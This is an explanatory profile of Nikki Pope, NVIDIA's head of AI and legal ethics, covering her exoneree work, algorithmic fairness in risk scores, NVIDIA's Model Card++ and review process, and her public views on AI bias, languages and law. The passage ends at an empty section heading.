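# Nikki Pope's AI ethics work and public positions at NVIDIA

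## From wrongful-conviction work to NVIDIA

Nikki Pope, a lawyer from Brookhaven, Mississippi, has been the head of AI and legal ethics at NVIDIA since 2020 and is the first person to hold the post. NVIDIA is a California company once known mainly for the graphics chips in gaming computers. Those chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), also suit artificial intelligence, and developers now use them to train and run models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The company also sells software for the chips and builds AI models, some of them for customers. Pope advises the teams that build these models.

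Pope came to her job at NVIDIA after careers in marketing and corporate law, and fifteen years of involvement with people convicted in American courts of crimes they did not commit. Nearly all of this account comes from Pope, her employers or her former schools. The dates are reasonably consistent across these sources, but some of the job titles are not.

### Career before NVIDIA

Pope's biographies list her jobs in different orders. The speaker page *Nikki Pope*, from the technology trade show CES, puts "law professor" before her years at the law firm Cooley, while the Kellogg School of Management wrote in a June 2024 alumni profile that she gave up a professorship to join NVIDIA. Santa Clara Law's (2018) announcement of her hiring is the best guide because it dates several of the posts.

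Pope earned an economics degree from Carleton College and, in 1986, an MBA from Kellogg. She then worked in sales, marketing and advertising for Corning, J. Walter Thompson, American Express, Comcast and others. In 2004 she graduated with honors from Santa Clara University's law school, in Silicon Valley. The release mentions both Cooley and the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice but doesn't make clear which came first. According to an undated profile on the law school's website, *Nikki D. Pope*, she went to the Justice Department in Washington straight after graduating, did not like living there, and returned to the Bay Area to join Cooley, where she handled venture financings and other deals for young companies.

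From 2010 to 2012 she was a Teaching Scholar at Santa Clara. She then returned to Cooley, this time working mostly for public companies and nonprofits. KQED's *Life After a Wrongful Conviction*, a radio program from March 2015, still introduced her as a Cooley attorney. In June 2018 Santa Clara made her managing director of its High Tech Law Institute, the hub for the school's work on intellectual property, biotech and privacy. In a statement at the time, the dean stressed her marketing skills and her plans to court law firms and companies. Neither of her titles in the release was professor. NVIDIA's *Nikki Pope* credits her with a decade at Cooley, which fits these dates if her two periods there are combined.

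In 2005, a year out of law school, Pope joined the advisory board of the Northern California Innocence Project alongside her paid work. The project is a legal clinic at Santa Clara University that works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. Its lawyers started in 2001 after hearing that legislation was coming to permit DNA testing after a conviction, as the clinic's legal director, Linda Starr, recalled in KALW's *How wrongful convictions happen*. Pope was not a criminal lawyer, but she was close enough to the clinic to step in as its interim executive director in 2012, before the university's *David Onek Named Executive Director of Northern California Innocence Project* (2013) announced a permanent one.

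### The book and the Pruno Fund

Pope got the idea for a book that same year from a public speaking workshop for exonerees, people officially cleared after a conviction, according to her publisher's biography, Post Hill Press' *Nikki D. Pope*. She asked Courtney Lance, a friend from her school days in Chicago, to write it with her. They planned a prison cookbook but found a better subject through the interviews, Lance explained in The Daily Leader's *Author features the exonerated* (2016). The book came out in 2015 as *Pruno, Ramen, and a Side of Hope*, a title that keeps the food theme and refers to pruno, alcohol that prisoners make for themselves.

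The book tells the stories of ten exonerees through the legal case, the exoneree's own account, and the account of someone who loved them. It argues mostly by example about how convictions go wrong. In an excerpt that The Chicago Reporter published, Sabrina Butler describes losing her baby son in Mississippi in April 1989. Police arrested her for his murder the next day, and eleven months later a court sentenced her to death. She was eighteen. By her account, she met her full defense team two days before the trial, one of her two lawyers was drunk throughout, and they advised her not to testify. She spent two years and nine months on death row. Medical evidence later proved that the boy had died of an illness.

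Arthur Carmona, whose story is also in the book, was sentenced to twelve years for armed robbery after a witness misidentified him in a lineup. The Pruno Fund (2022) blamed the mistake on a Lakers cap in its announcement of a series of interviews with exonerees. The announcement also describes Kristine Bunch, who spent seventeen years in prison for murder and arson because of misleading forensic evidence from a federal agency. It cites an estimate, which it attributes to the National Registry of Exonerations, that between 2% and 10% of people in American prisons are innocent. The range is wide because exonerations count only the errors that somebody has found. There had been a little over 3,000 exonerations since 1989.

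Overturning a conviction takes more than casting doubt on it. In the review *Pruno, Ramen, and a Side of Hope*, Bernstein (2016), a reader with no connection to the authors, notes that prisoners in some states must show that no reasonable jury could have convicted them. Some have had to sue the state to learn that it holds evidence that might clear them, and then sue again to have it tested.

After release, exonerees do not qualify for the state programs meant to keep parolees from reoffending, because they never offended. Most also receive no compensation, Pope wrote in Santa Clara Magazine (2018). Panelists including Pope's co-contributors told a university audience that exonerees come out to unfamiliar technology and must explain the gap in their lives to everyone they meet (Ang, *Stories of Surviving Wrongful Conviction*, 2019). Pope and Lance were surprised to find so little bitterness.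 Bernstein admired the book's portraits but thought its one flaw was the lack of a call to action. That complaint is fair, since the publisher promised, in a blurb that Walmart reprints, that the book would show readers how to help fix the system.

Pope and Lance set up a small charity, the Pruno Fund, in 2017, with Pope as president and Lance as treasurer. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year gives its mission as grants to exonerated individuals. The grants help them buy necessities when they are first released. The fund also trains exonerees as public speakers and finds them paid engagements. Pope still runs it. In 2024 it took in $87,031 and spent $126,264, including $27,716 in grants, according to that year's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. She worked nine hours a week for the fund that year, unpaid. These filings are among the few records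 of her work that do not depend on an interview or a biography, although they are still the fund's own declarations, which paid tax preparers drew up.

### Risk assessment tools

Pope traces her interest in algorithms to the Innocence Project, which she said led her to look at the use of technology in criminal justice (*AI Mythbusting*, an undated episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up). At the High Tech Law Institute, she researched predictive algorithms. The ones that concerned her were risk assessment tools, which score how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court. These tools compare facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier convictions, with records of what happened to similar people. A judge sees the score when deciding on bail or a sentence.

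Courts had a respectable reason to want such tools. Under cash bail, whether people await trial at home or in jail depends on whether they can pay. The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained* recounts that officials who came to see this as unjust needed another way to decide whom to hold, and many turned to risk scores. Two months after Pope's appointment to the institute, California's governor signed a law to replace cash bail with a system that relied partly on algorithms (voters rejected it in a 2020 referendum). In November 2018, the American Constitution Society (2018) counted at least twenty-eight states that used risk assessment in sentencing and at least six that had adopted it statewide for pretrial decisions.

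One objection is that private companies build some of the tools and keep their workings secret. Brenner et al. (2020) point out in a law review article on the constitutional problems that this prevents anyone outside from establishing exactly how a score came about. A defendant therefore can't challenge the score in the way they could cross-examine a witness.

The other objection is algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people that arises from its data, design or use. A program can be biased even if race is not one of its inputs. The Computer History Museum's *Computers versus Crime* explains that American police and courts arrest and convict people of color more often, so a record of earlier convictions partly stands in for race. Bias can also appear when the records are perfect. To illustrate with numbers that are not Pope's, suppose a tool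 flags some people as high risk in two groups of 100 people each.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders the tool wrongly flags | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each group, and flagged people are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to, so its maker can truthfully claim that it treats the groups alike. But a person in the first group who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in the second.

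A speaker on a panel at UVA Law, the University of Virginia's law school, explained the two standards at work here. Predictive accuracy starts from the score and asks whether it forecasts equally well for both groups. Error rate balance starts from what people went on to do, and asks whether those who did not reoffend had the same chance of a low score. One would like to have both. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in a 2017 paper, *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, why that is generally impossible. The rate of wrong flags in any group follows from three other quantities:

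wrong-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. In the example v and c are both 0.6, so the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in each group. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, which gives wrong-flag rates of 40% and 10%. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes some wrong flags, v, c and the wrong-flag rate cannot all be equal across the groups. Suppose a better tool cut the wrong-flag rate in the first group to 10% and still caught 30 of its 50 reoffenders. It would then flag 35 people there, and a flag would mean an 86% chance of reoffending, compared with 60% in the second group.

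So the dispute is partly about which unfairness to accept, and more accurate arithmetic will not end it. *Reprogramming Fairness*, a 2020 law article, favors equal error rates and takes as its model affirmative action in university admissions, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 2023. The 50 and the 20 are also open to question, because courts observe arrests rather than reoffending. If police watch one group more closely, its figure is too high before the tool is even used.

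Pope's position on risk assessment is hard to establish. She has spoken of writing papers on predictive algorithms, and the Santa Clara profile credits her with three law review articles, but searches turn up no published paper of hers on risk assessment. The only article they turn up, *Snipping Private Ryan* (Pope, 2004), is from the year she graduated and is about whether a third party may edit a film to remove what it finds objectionable. It is therefore not possible to check which tools she studied or what she found.

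### Recruitment

Nevertheless, NVIDIA and Kellogg both say the research was what interested the company. By Pope's account, an old contact mattered too. A former partner at her old law firm, who was by then at NVIDIA, called to ask whether she wanted a position the company had just created, head of AI and legal ethics. She did not know what that was, but she had been trying to get into NVIDIA for years, and she joined in 2020.

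Pope told Tech'ed Up that her research had been "very eye-opening" about the problems with AI, especially for women and minorities. She told the Kellogg School of Management that people assume a machine cannot be biased, and her reply was, "It may be a machine, but people built it." NVIDIA says her work with exonerees informs the ethics side of her job.

Wrongful convictions and risk scores are less alike than they seem. In the convictions that Pope and Lance wrote about, witnesses, lawyers and forensic experts made mistakes about past events, which evidence could eventually expose. A risk score is a guess about the future. If a judge jails someone because of a wrong score, that person never gets the chance to show that they would have come back to court, and DNA evidence can't show it either.

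## Ethics review and model documentation at NVIDIA

Pope told Tech'ed Up that her job is to think about the ethics of AI generally: which vendors NVIDIA works with, how it trains its models and on what data, which models it releases, and which uses it will or won't support. That covers nearly everything the company does with AI, but it doesn't mean she makes those decisions. NVIDIA calls her in-house counsel and an "internal advisor to development teams", and the people a company lawyer advises can usually choose not to follow the advice.

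She still held the post in March 2026, when NVIDIA's speaker list for its annual conference, *Hear From Industry Visionaries That Were at GTC 2026*, gave her title as senior director, AI and legal ethics. That rank is below vice president in most American companies.

Pope began the job by talking to engineers, who make up most of the staff. She told the Kellogg School of Management that she wanted to learn what processes they already had and add ethical checks to those, an idea she credits to an operations course she took there. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in practice. NVIDIA develops its products on a "V-model". The left arm of the V runs down from general requirements to detailed design, and the right arm runs back up through the tests, so that each design stage has a matching test stage. Teams identify hazards while they design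 the product and check for them at the matching test. They repeat this if the product changes significantly or something goes badly wrong.

### The four principles

NVIDIA calls its program for this work Trustworthy AI. Pope set out its four principles in a 2024 article for the company blog, NVIDIA's *What Is Trustworthy AI?*

The first is privacy. Pope asks developers to consider which data is "socially responsible to use" as well as which is legal. When they use a person's image, voice, artistic work or health records, she asks them to evaluate whether that person has given appropriate consent. She also recommends federated learning, in which several hospitals or banks train a model together while each keeps its records on its own servers.

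The second principle, safety and security, is that a system should perform as intended and resist misuse. For this, NVIDIA offers NeMo Guardrails, open-source software that can restrict a chatbot's subjects and sources. The third, transparency, means that a model's users and stakeholders can find out how it works. Under the last, nondiscrimination, Pope wants developers to go beyond antidiscrimination law and look for signs that an algorithm treats some people worse. She includes cultural bias and bias introduced when people label training data.

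The article is partly an advertisement, and most of its principles lead to an NVIDIA product. As a result, the main remedy it offers under nondiscrimination is synthetic data, such as artificial scenes of extreme weather and traffic accidents for training self-driving cars. Those gaps are worth filling, but weather and accident scenes don't address discrimination against groups of people.

NVIDIA's wording of the privacy principle is also narrower than Pope's, because it leaves out the question of what is socially responsible. In the company's sustainability report for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, the aim is to deliver models that comply with privacy and data protection laws.

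### Testing by employee groups

Pope's team recruits some of its product testers from NVIDIA's community resource groups, which are employee groups often for people from an underrepresented background. Members can volunteer to test new chatbots, image models and other products for unintended bias, which engineers then correct. Pope has said a company can correct bias by making sure the training data represents the people who will use the model, or by adding guardrails afterwards. Guardrails are quicker to add, but they don't change what the model has learned.

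Volunteers can find things that standard tests miss, because a standard test measures only what its designers thought of. A volunteer may notice, for example, that a speech model has trouble with her grandmother's accent. But volunteers see one answer at a time, and some bias appears only in the totals. In the earlier example of a risk score that wrongly flagged 40% of one group and 10% of another, no single score would have looked wrong. The volunteers also all work for a technology company, so they are unlikely to resemble the poorest or least educated people a product might affect.

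Pope did not give Kellogg an example of a flaw the volunteers had found or the number of products tested. The groups still exist and have an entry in NVIDIA's sustainability report for fiscal 2026, although the report's chapter on staff, called "People, Diversity, and Inclusion" a year earlier, is now called "Our People".

### Model Card++

A model card is a short document stating what an AI model is for, how it was trained and tested, and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers proposed the format in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to disclose, among other things, how well a model performs for different demographic groups, since a good average can hide poor results for a small group. The NTIA, a US government agency, reports in *AI System Disclosures* that many developers now release such documents voluntarily and often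 cite that paper.

Model Card++ is NVIDIA's extended model card. It keeps the usual overview and adds four sections, called subcards, on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, an NVIDIA post that Pope co-wrote, outlines their contents. Developers use the subcards to report what they did to reduce unwanted bias, what training data they collected and how, whether it includes personal data, and what risks and technical limits they know of. The explainability subcard covers the intended users and the logic the model uses to reach a result.

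While designing the format, the company found that its existing cards had an ethics section but that it could disclose much more, including the demographic make-up of datasets and performance figures for each group. It hired a consultant on algorithmic bias to work out how to assess bias while complying with privacy law. Two of the four principles conflict here, because checking whether a model works as well for Black users as for white users requires knowing which users are Black, and privacy law can restrict the collection of that information.

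Each card also contains the "++ Promise", a checklist of the steps NVIDIA takes to make its models trustworthy. The subcards can help a customer choose between two NVIDIA models if developers fill them in candidly, but the promise can't, because it describes the company's general approach and appears in every card.

NVIDIA supports the design with a survey of developers, in which 90% agreed that model cards are important and 70% would recommend them as they were. The post gives neither the number of respondents nor the questions, and some respondents used NVIDIA's models. Taken at face value, the 70% figure suggests that most developers were fairly content with ordinary cards. They most wanted to see performance and licensing information, which belongs in the overview, and ranked ethical considerations third. But respondents also asked for more about safety, security and training data, particularly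 unwanted bias in the data, so the survey gives the new sections some support.

The post dates Model Card++ to 2020. Pope joined that summer, so she would have had about six months to help create it. The date may be right, but the only support for it is NVIDIA's own statement, and the same post introduces the format as new. Her co-author Michael Boone told his old university that he found his first role at NVIDIA during the pandemic, worked on computer vision products, and came to Trustworthy AI through a side project (Wake Forest University's *Alum Ensures AI Transparency and Responsibility at NVIDIA*). That sequence fits a later date better, at least for his part in the work.

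The co-authors share the credit. Boone leads a small team that oversees transparency in NVIDIA's software releases and builds tools for it. NVIDIA describes co-author Dina Yared as a program manager in charge of the company's transparency documentation, and co-author Chaowei Xiao as a research scientist who specializes in security and privacy.

By the fiscal 2025 report, more than 500 NVIDIA models met the Model Card++ standard, and the company had released its template for others to use. Pope told Kellogg that she hoped this kind of disclosure would become normal across the industry. The figure measures documentation, and a model can meet the standard and still work badly for some group, as long as its card lists the problem.

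### The card generator

Writing hundreds of cards by hand is slow, and laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require such documentation. In 2026 NVIDIA introduced the model card generator, which drafts the cards automatically. It had announced the tool by May 30, according to an outside summary, Classmethod's *Detecting Documentation Gaps Before AI Model Release*. Nothing credits Pope with the tool. The announcement's named author is Pratyusha Maiti, a software engineer who, according to NVIDIA's *Pratyusha Maiti*, develops tools for transparency and documentation.

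A user gives the generator a web address or a file. The program collects the model's code, configuration files and documentation and splits them into passages. For each field of the card, it finds the most relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the entry. After a validation step checks the answers, the program arranges them into an overview and four subcards for a person to review. NVIDIA claims that this takes under a minute for most repositories. But in its own tests of the overview alone, two of the four NVIDIA models took longer than a minute, and models from other companies averaged about 80 seconds.

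In NVIDIA's standard test, the generator completed 91% of fields, and 76% of the completed fields were correct. When the company deleted the documentation from the same repositories and ran the generator again, completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%.

The two accuracy figures have different denominators. The 76% is a share of the fields the tool filled in, while the 28% is a share of "verifiable" fields. NVIDIA does not define "verifiable", and the term may cover fields the tool left blank. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that accuracy fell by almost two thirds.

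NVIDIA also states that the tool "doesn't compensate by guessing" and marks a field as not found when it cannot fill it confidently. The 28% figure doesn't show whether this is true unless the number of verifiable fields is also known. On a card with 100 fields, the tool would fill in 61 without documentation and leave 39 blank. If all 100 fields were verifiable, 28 would be right and 33 of the 61 completed fields would be wrong. If only 50 were verifiable, 14 would be right and the other 36 could all be blank, so the tool might have made no detectable errors.

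The better evidence against NVIDIA's statement is that only 76% of the fields the tool completed were correct, even with full documentation. On the imaginary card, that means 22 wrong entries and only 9 blanks. The wrong entries could be called misreadings rather than guesses, but they are still harder for a reviewer to spot than blanks because they look the same as correct entries.

A more basic limit is that the tool works from material a model's developers have already produced, so if nobody tested the model for bias, it has no results to find. Oracle has put the tool into its cloud service, the first outside use that NVIDIA describes in any detail. Oracle's version relies mainly on a different language model from the one in NVIDIA's tests, so the accuracy figures may not apply to it.

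### Who can stop a release

According to NVIDIA's fiscal 2025 report, teams must meet model requirements and obtain dataset approvals before releasing a model, whether or not they intend to sell it. A dashboard tracks how many of the essential steps a model has completed, and NVIDIA uses tools from an outside company, QuantPi, to help test high-risk models. The report does not name the person who gives the approvals.

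Simkin and colleagues describe a scheme, in effect from August 2025, that assigns each product one of five risk levels. The scheme scores each product on its intended use, its capabilities and how far it acts on its own, and the highest of the three scores sets the level.

| Level | What can put a product there | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail use; object detection | Engineers document test results |
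| 2 | Education or finance; text generation | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Healthcare or transportation; molecule discovery | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | Defense; biometric identification | The business unit leader approves a detailed assessment |
| 5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities; agents that act without the user's approval | An independent committee approves a detailed assessment |

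Pope's office has no sign-off of its own at any level. At level 4, the head of the business unit decides, and presumably also wants the product to succeed. At level 5, the decision goes to an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. That committee draws its members from the company's engineering, business and legal staff, so at best it is independent of the product team, not of the company. The sustainability report describes the committee's role as advising, which is weaker than approving. Neither document states whether Pope sits on it.

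The committee may have had little to approve. Simkin and colleagues put frontier models, meaning models more advanced than any in existence, at level 5, and say NVIDIA was not developing any. A fully autonomous agent would also be level 5. But a team can lower a product from level 5 to level 4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then technically restricting it to those conditions. This is sensible because a restricted product is usually safer, but it also moves the decision from the committee to the business unit.

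The list of uses is not meant to be exhaustive, but it surprisingly omits criminal justice, Pope's old subject. Policing might count as security, and face recognition would reach level 4 as biometric identification, but a program that helps a judge set bail has no obvious place on the list.

For products that need a detailed assessment, teams also score each hazard:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

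Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, strike faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The total ranges from 1 to 64. In the authors' example, a model that could spread disinformation scores 49 at first, then 5 after the team blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark to the output.

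The formula cannot produce 49. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64, so the example is probably only illustrative. A starting score of 48 is possible, as 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1), and the three safeguards could reduce it to 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that blocking prompts makes a highly probable hazard very improbable. If the filter only reduced frequency to 3, the final score would be 15. The authors concede that a single risk's exact score gives little insight and that comparisons between models are more useful. Those comparisons still depend on how honestly each team judges its own safeguards.

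There are no publicly known cases of the review stopping a release or changing a product. This is weak evidence that none exist, because companies rarely publicize such cases and a lawyer's advice to her employer is normally confidential. Without such cases, outsiders can judge only the review's procedure.

NVIDIA's rules are clearer for its customers. The terms for NIM, its packaged AI models, require all use to be consistent with the company's Trustworthy AI terms, according to *AI Ethics and Trustworthy AI Requirement*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such agreements.

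### Training data

A public test of these principles came in August 2024, when the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked messages and documents, that NVIDIA was downloading enormous quantities of video from YouTube and other sources to train an AI model. When employees raised legal concerns, managers told them that executives had approved the work. NVIDIA replied that it complied with the letter and the spirit of copyright law. There is no evidence that Pope took part in the decision.

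NVIDIA's reply may be correct, but it addresses only the legal part of the standard in Pope's article from earlier that year. The standard also covered whether the use was socially responsible and whether people had consented to the use of their image, voice or artistic work. People who post a video on YouTube have agreed to let others watch it, but few can have had AI training in mind.

Pope had touched on the subject in early 2024, in Techopedia's *The Big Interview With Nikki Pope*, though the question was about companies that want to use language models, not NVIDIA's data. She advised those companies to comply with intellectual property law, which differs between countries, and to consider how a violation, "perceived or otherwise", could damage their brand.

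By its own account, NVIDIA has met the stricter standard at least once. Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA worked with the picture agency Getty Images to create datasets with "strict and comprehensive consent" for copyrighted material and attribution to the creators. Getty could offer that because it already had contracts with its photographers. Most video on the internet isn't covered by such contracts, so a developer who insisted on consent would have to ask each creator or do without their videos.

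## Her positions on bias, language and AI law

Pope has said far more in public about AI in general than about NVIDIA's own data. Most of her general comments come from the Techopedia interview in early 2024, the Tech'ed Up podcast (online by July 2024), and a March 2026 panel at GTC, NVIDIA's annual conference.

She has sat on other panels, but little of what she said there is on record. CES listed her for a Deloitte session on governing AI risk on Tuesday, January 9, which matches the 2024 calendar. In March 2024, she joined a GTC panel on the ethics of generative AI. Futurum Group's *AI in Context* (2024) covers the discussion but attributes no remarks to her. Black Hat (2024), a computer security conference, named her as a speaker that August. The following March, NVIDIA (2025) held a GTC panel on regulation and security that included someone with her job title.

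### The CEO test

Pope believes that machines inherit bias from the people and data behind them. On Tech'ed Up, she illustrated this with a test from "the early days of image generation". She typed "American company CEO" and got four middle-aged white men. When she added "diverse", she got some men with blond hair and some with dark hair. Further attempts produced three white men and one Asian man, but never a woman or a Black person. She didn't name the program or say when she ran the test, so nobody can repeat it.

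Her first result is weak evidence by itself. If a quarter of the CEOs a program drew were women, about a third of its four-picture sets would still show only men (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Her later attempts are stronger evidence, because she asked for variety and the program changed the hair color.

Pope added that image generators had become much better. She said the same prompt would now give her one woman in four, "because 25 percent of CEOs in the US are women". *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites government statistics showing that 31% of chief executives were women in 2023.

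Gupta and Brown asked four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of freely available image generators, for 100 pictures of each of twenty occupations. A face-analysis program classified 76% of the people pictured as men. Depending on the version, women's share of the images was on average 20 to 31 percentage points lower than their share of those jobs in the United States. Women are 82% of American social workers but were only 22% of those generated by version 2.1. The newest version had the smallest average gap, but the one before it had the largest.

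None of the four is a current model. In a small comparison across five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew men 68.5% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions. That supports Pope's claim of improvement, though the OpenAI figure comes from only 100 pictures.

### Which mix is fair?

Pope explains the one woman in four by taking the present workforce as the target. Her remedy for bias is training data that represents a model's users, which implies a different target. Women make up about half of most communities, so a program that followed that target might draw two women in four.

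Researchers use both kinds of target. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares pictures with labor statistics and finds that image generators exaggerate the share of men in stereotypically male jobs. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) instead treats any significant departure from an equal split as bias. It used 50 pictures per profession, so a generator that matched Pope's 25% would draw 12 or 13 women as CEOs and clearly fail this test.

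Labor statistics are easy to look up, and they suit someone illustrating an article about who runs American companies. But Pope's own premise creates a problem. If discrimination helped keep women out of top jobs, a program that copies the statistics reproduces that bias more accurately than before.

There is no agreed number for a fairer mix, however, and attempts to produce one can overshoot. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested adding instructions about diversity to the prompt. With those instructions, DALL·E 3 drew only women as CEOs, and Grok-2 Image left white people out of several occupations almost entirely.

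Whatever the right default is, a program should follow a user's specific request, and the one Pope tested didn't. When the user doesn't specify, the developer has to pick a target, and the bias section of a Model Card++ would be a sensible place to state it.

### Two hiring examples

In early 2024 Pope gave Techopedia two examples of bias in hiring. One was a study from the previous year in which, she said, chatbots labeled men "listeners" and "thinkers" and women "beauty" and "grace". She didn't name the study, but the words match those in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* by Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023).

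Wan and colleagues made male and female versions of Wikipedia biographies and asked two language models to turn them into reference letters. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters, and Alpaca, a small research model from Stanford, produced 4,228. The researchers then counted the words and used a classifier to distinguish "agentic" sentences about leading and achieving from "communal" ones about helping and getting along.

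Both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences for men. From the same biography, ChatGPT described the woman as "great to work with" and the man as "a standout in the industry". The test statistic for ChatGPT was 10.47, which rules out chance but doesn't measure the size of the difference. If half the letters were for each sex, the difference is about 0.27 standard deviations, so the average man's letter was more agentic than roughly 61% of the women's. This is modest but could matter when many candidates are close. The men's letters from both models were also more formal and more positive, but two of those four results missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

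Pope's summary of the study is slightly inaccurate. The lists she drew on show which nouns appeared disproportionately often in letters for men or for women, not what the models called the candidates. Three of her four words came only from Alpaca, which few employers are likely to have used. "Listeners" appears near "actor" and "entertainer" on Alpaca's list, so it may well refer to a performer's audience.

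Her other example was an Amazon résumé-review tool that was biased against women. She said Amazon stopped using it in 2018, but the company had already abandoned it when the story became public that year. The example fits her idea of inherited bias well because the tool had learned from past applications, most of which came from men.

Both examples are old by the standards of the field. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women.

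The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, returned a yes for white names 2.1 percentage points more often than for Black names, and favored men by 1.9 points. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3 points. Of the twelve newer models tested on gender, ten favored women, one of them by 5.8 points. OpenAI's most recent model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

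These results complicate the idea that models inherit bias. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names resembles the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found at large American companies. The newer models also learned from human-written text, yet most of them show the opposite preference. Gao and colleagues suspect that the adjustments developers make after initial training are responsible. If so, people are still the source of the bias, as Pope says, but they introduced it while trying to correct bias. The comparison over time depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023.

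Pope told Techopedia that companies must watch whether their AI treats groups adversely because of a characteristic like gender or race. Her advice to employers applies whichever group the AI prefers.

### Languages

Pope calls language a passion project. She points out that there are about 7,000 spoken or signed languages and that AI works well in only a few. On Tech'ed Up she imagined a pregnant woman who speaks Swahili and needs medical help from a system that doesn't understand her. Converting English to Swahili with a dictionary would miss slang and local words that a diagnosis might depend on. Pope has relatives in Cajun country and among the Gullah Geechee of South Carolina, and says she can't understand half of their English. She therefore thinks it "presumptuous" for a technology company to assume it knows what such communities need.

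She proposes instead that communities build and own AI in their own languages. She gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that built a speech recognition model.

A developer trains such a model on recordings paired with transcripts. The model predicts the text of each recording, and the training process adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the transcript. The developer then tests it on recordings not used in training and counts the words it gets wrong. Obtaining the pairs is the hard part for a language with few transcribed recordings.

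By Pope's account, the station first won the support of the community's elders, who already trusted it. People then told stories and read articles aloud for the recordings. Reading aloud takes less work because the transcript already exists, but stories are closer to how people talk. Te Hiku now licenses access to the model, and the revenue goes back into the community. Pope did not say how many hours of speech the station collected, how accurate the model is or what the license permits, so the example supports her point about ownership better than it supports any claim about quality.

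The main alternative is a large multilingual model, which a big company trains on many languages at once. A language with few recordings can benefit from what the model learns from related languages. Māori, for instance, has much in common with Tahitian and Hawaiian. Such a model also costs a small community nothing to build. Te Hiku had a broadcaster's equipment and an audience that trusted it, and most of the 7,000 languages have no comparable organization. Pope herself told Techopedia that building a model is expensive and takes skilled developers.

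Pope's objection to translation doesn't fully apply to these models. They learn from speech and text in the language itself, including slang if the data has any, rather than converting English with a dictionary. They can still be poor at languages with little data, but more recordings can fix that. Her argument about ownership is stronger. Even if a company's model transcribed Māori perfectly, the company would decide what to charge, what to do with the recordings and whether to keep supporting the language.

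A community could also combine the two approaches by adapting a free multilingual model with its own recordings and keeping control of both the recordings and the adapted model. Either way, it would need computing power, which NVIDIA sells.

### Existing law

Pope starts from the view that AI is a product already subject to existing rules on intellectual property, product liability and privacy. In the Techopedia interview, she cited a warning to companies from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". *No new acronyms required*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes much the same case for 2026 but allows for narrow additions to existing law where the gaps are undeniable.

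Pope has been careful about copyright. When asked about the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, she summarized the newspaper's allegations and said it would be interesting to see how plaintiffs argued, but she did not say whether training on copyrighted work without permission is legal. She warned that American fair use, which permits limited copying, does not exist in the EU. She is right about the doctrine, but EU law has its own exceptions, including one for text and data mining that copyright owners can opt out of.

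She had reason to be careful, because by March 2024 NVIDIA was facing a lawsuit over copyrighted training data, as Quartz's *Nvidia's lawyer says IP law probably won't apply to AI models* notes. The lawyer in the headline is Iain Cunningham, NVIDIA's deputy general counsel, who sat on the GTC panel with Pope that month. He was talking about whether anyone can own what a model produces, not about what developers may train it on.

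Her example for defamation was a chatbot that in April 2023 falsely accused a law professor of sexual assault and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. If the professor sued, she said, a key question would be whether the company that deployed the chatbot or the person who typed the prompt is liable. She didn't answer that question or mention a third candidate, the developer of the underlying model, which is often a different company from the one that deploys it. NVIDIA builds models for customers, so it can easily be that developer.

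The example shows that existing law can cover AI and still leave much unsettled. Defamation law clearly applies to a false accusation, but courts still have to work out who was at fault, and they do that slowly, one case at a time. A case about hiring software is more encouraging. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face claims under existing discrimination law that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminated.

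### Testing and certification

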